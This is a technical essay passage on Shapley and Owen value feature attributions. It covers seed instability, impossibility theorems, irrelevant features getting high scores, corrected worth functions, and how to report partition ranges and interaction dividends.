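Retraining causes a similar problem. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, describe a credit model with two strongly correlated features, annual income and debt-to-income ratio. If the lender retrains it with different random seeds, SHAP can rank income first about half the time. They point out that the lender's notice under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act would then depend on the seed. In their survey of 77 public datasets, 68% showed unstable rankings of this kind. They prove that if equally good models rank correlated features in opposite orders, no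 ranking can at once reflect each model, stay the same after retraining, and put every feature in order.

As with income and rent, grouping the two features would stabilize only their total. Caraker and colleagues instead average the scores over at least 25 retrained models and report ties. This makes the ranking less sensitive to the random seed, but if all the models contain the same three-way interaction, each average still depends on how the lender groups the features.

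### Why impossibility results cover every partition

Bilodeau and colleagues study what a user can infer from a feature's score about the model's behaviour near one input, such as whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of approval. They treat this as a hypothesis test and prove that for sufficiently flexible models, such as ordinary neural networks, no test based on the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing. The theorem covers every method that is *complete*, their term for efficient, and *linear*, which here means that in a model without interactions each feature's score depends only on that feature's own term.

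The Owen value is complete and linear under any partition, so the theorem applies to it as well. The proof shows why grouping can't help. It uses models that depend on a single feature $x_j$, where completeness and linearity leave only one possible score:

$$f(x_j)-\mathbb E[f(X_j)]$$

We can make $f$ rise or fall near the applicant's income, then adjust it at distant incomes until the average gives any score we choose. Two models can therefore have the same score even though one rises near the applicant's income and the other falls. Neither model has interactions, so changing the partition doesn't change the score.

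This is a worst-case result, and the scores may be more reliable for a particular model. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that for a simple family of one-feature models, $ax^n-x$ with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, the sign of the score is wrong for at least a quarter of the models. In their experiments with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets, SHAP performed close to random guessing on almost every task. They used SHAP's image masker for the images, so those attributions already had a coalition structure.

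They advise defining the task and querying the model directly. To find out whether a model reacts to a watermark covering ten pixels, an analyst varies those pixels and observes the output. They calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect a reaction more than 90% of the time without false alarms, provided the output can't change too abruptly. The analyst still has to choose a group of pixels, but the question determines which pixels belong in it.

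### Irrelevant features with high scores

Huang and Marques-Silva objected that Shapley values don't track which features are relevant to a prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) says that an irrelevant feature is never necessary to keep or change the prediction. Such a feature needn't be a null player, and *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that it can have a nonzero Shapley value while a relevant feature has a value of zero.

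*Towards trustable SHAP scores* gives an example of a model that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is on. When feature 1 is off, the output is 3/2 if feature 2 is on and −1/2 if it is off. For the input with both features on, the output is 1, and feature 1 is enough to guarantee it. Yet feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores 1/4. The scores are correct averages, but they don't identify which feature guarantees the prediction. Feature 2 scores higher because the mean output is 3/4 and learning that feature 2 is on raises the expected output to 5/4. No grouping can fix this, because a game with two players has no three-way dividend.

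With three features, grouping changes the scores but doesn't fix them either. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, list the expected output for every coalition in a model where only feature 1 is relevant. From those numbers one can calculate the scores for all five partitions:

| Grouping | Feature 1 (relevant) | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
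|---|---|---|---|
| No groups, or one group | 0 | 0.083 | −0.500 |
| {1}, {2, 3} | 0.042 | 0.063 | −0.521 |
| {1, 2}, {3} | −0.021 | 0.063 | −0.458 |
| {1, 3}, {2} | −0.021 | 0.125 | −0.521 |

The only relevant feature has the smallest absolute score in every row. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model with misleading scores, so the problem isn't confined to decision trees.

### Correcting the worth function

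*Towards trustable SHAP scores* keeps the Shapley value but replaces the game with one in which a coalition is worth 1 if fixing its features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. A feature's Shapley value is then zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant. In the two-feature example, feature 1 gets a value of 1 and feature 2 gets 0.

The guarantee that a zero score means an irrelevant feature doesn't survive grouping. Suppose a classifier outputs yes when A and at least one of B1 and B2 are on. In the input being explained, all three are on. The corrected game has the same structure as the earlier example of the box and its keys. Both B1 and B2 are relevant, but B2's Owen value is zero under the grouping {A, B1}, {B2}. An analyst who wants zero to mean irrelevant therefore needs both the corrected worth function and ungrouped scores.

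Computing the corrected scores is also NP-hard for some classifiers whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed quickly. A version that takes less computation keeps SHAP's algorithm but replaces the model's output with 1 if the prediction is close enough to the original and 0 if not. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs, SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 inputs, and the modified version never did. This result is encouraging, but the modified version isn't guaranteed to avoid the error in general.

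Létoffé and colleagues' tool nuSHAP estimates the corrected scores by checking guarantees against a sample of the model's behaviour. They compared its top five features with SHAP's, using a measure of overlap from 0 to 1. Overlap averaged 0.84 for a decision tree that classifies irises and 0 for a network that classifies handwritten digits. They conclude that the two tools' results are essentially uncorrelated, which fits the larger datasets much better than the small ones. Low overlap also can't show which ranking a user needs, since the tools measure different things.

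*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) replaces the Shapley value with other power indices, which need only the smallest sets of features that guarantee the prediction. The Deegan–Packel index, for example, splits the credit equally between these sets and then equally within each. For the box and its keys, the sets are {A, B1} and {A, B2}, so A gets 1/2 and each key gets 1/4. These match the Owen values with the keys grouped, although the index uses no grouping, and A would still get 1/2 if there were a hundred keys.

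### Stating the partition and reporting a range

The easiest remedy is for analysts to state which partition they used and why, along with the player list, the output scale and the replacement for absent features. It works best if they choose the partition before they see any scores, so they can't pick one for the scores it produces. Readers still won't know how much the choice of partition changed the scores.

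Reporting the range of each feature's scores over several partitions would show readers which claims survive a change of grouping. If the analyst has already measured the worth of every coalition, this requires no further model runs. For six features, 64 worths are enough to calculate the Owen values for all 203 partitions. In the refusal example, income scores between −5 and −4 across the two groupings, and card balances score between −6 and −4. The lender can't say which of the two was the main reason, but can say that income, card balances and the amount requested all counted against the applicant.

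To test whether one feature ranks above another, the analyst should compare their scores within each partition, not just the ranges of those scores across partitions. The ranges can overlap even if one feature scores higher in every partition.

Analysts may disagree about which partitions are plausible. With the dividends, one can bound the score over all of them. For an interaction among $t\geq 3$ players, the Owen value gives each player a share between

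$$\frac{1}{\lfloor (t+1)^2/4\rfloor}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac12$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. The lower limit is 1/4 for three players, 1/6 for four and 1/9 for five. A player gets the largest share when it is alone and all the others form one group. It gets the smallest when it shares a group with about half of the players and the rest are alone. In the refusal example, income could score anywhere from −7 to −4 and card balances from −6 to −3, so their signs are safe under every partition of the six features. With many large interactions, the bounds will often be too wide to be useful.

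### Testing whether a group is a unit

Another approach is to measure which groups the model treats as units. Zheng, Deng and Zhang's ratio $Q(S)$ is meant to do this, but like their group attribution, it depends on how one describes the interactions. The two keys count as a poor unit with AND interactions, where the ratio is 0.4, but as a perfect unit with OR interactions, where it is 1.

An analyst can check whether merging features matters by comparing the group's Shapley value with the sum of its members' individual Shapley values. If the two are close, merging barely changes the features' total, and there is less need to argue about whether they belong together. But their individual scores may still change, and the gap may be small only because large effects cancel.

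### Reporting interactions

Dividends do not depend on the partition. A reader who has the complete list of them can compute the Owen value for any partition without access to the model.

The complete list has $2^n-1$ entries, which is 63 for six features and 1,048,575 for twenty. *The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) defines a shorter summary, with two numbers per feature, for explanations with a fixed baseline. A feature's *main effect* is its own dividend, and its *total effect* is the sum of every dividend it belongs to. The total effect equals the leave-one-out score, so twenty features need only 42 model runs. Neither number changes with the grouping. But they don't add up to the output, and both are zero for each of the two keys, so a reader of the summary wouldn't see that the keys matter.

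Interaction indices shorten the list by stopping at a chosen size, often pairs, and folding the larger interactions into the smaller ones. The *Shapley–Taylor index* for pairs keeps the dividends of single players and spreads every larger dividend equally over the pairs inside it. *Faith-Shap* looks for the game with only single and pairwise effects that best fits the worths of all coalitions, and requires an exact fit for the full set. For the box and its keys they give:

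| Entry | Dividend | Shapley–Taylor, up to pairs | Faith-Shap, up to pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B1 and B2, each alone | 0 | 0 | 1/6 |
| {A, B1} and {A, B2}, each | 1 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| {B1, B2} | 0 | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| All three | −1 | not listed | not listed |

Each column adds up to 1, and any of them gives the Shapley values if each pair's entry is split equally between its two players and any three-way entry equally among its three. The two truncated lists don't give the Owen values, however. If a reader treats either list as the whole game, A scores 2/3 under every partition, but A's real score is 1/2 or 3/4 when two players form a group, depending on which two. Stopping at pairs removes exactly the part of the game that makes grouping matter, and the reader can't tell that anything is missing. Stopping at trios keeps some of that part but mixes the three-way dividends with larger ones.

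Keeping the largest dividends seems better, however many players they involve. If the omitted dividends all belong to two or more players and their absolute values add up to $E$, no score is off by more than $E/2$ under any partition, because no player gets more than half of such a dividend. The number of dividends needed depends on the model. Ten players can form 1,023 coalitions, so if 80% to 85% of the interactions are negligible, as Zhou and colleagues found for stones on a Go board, about 150 to 200 remain.
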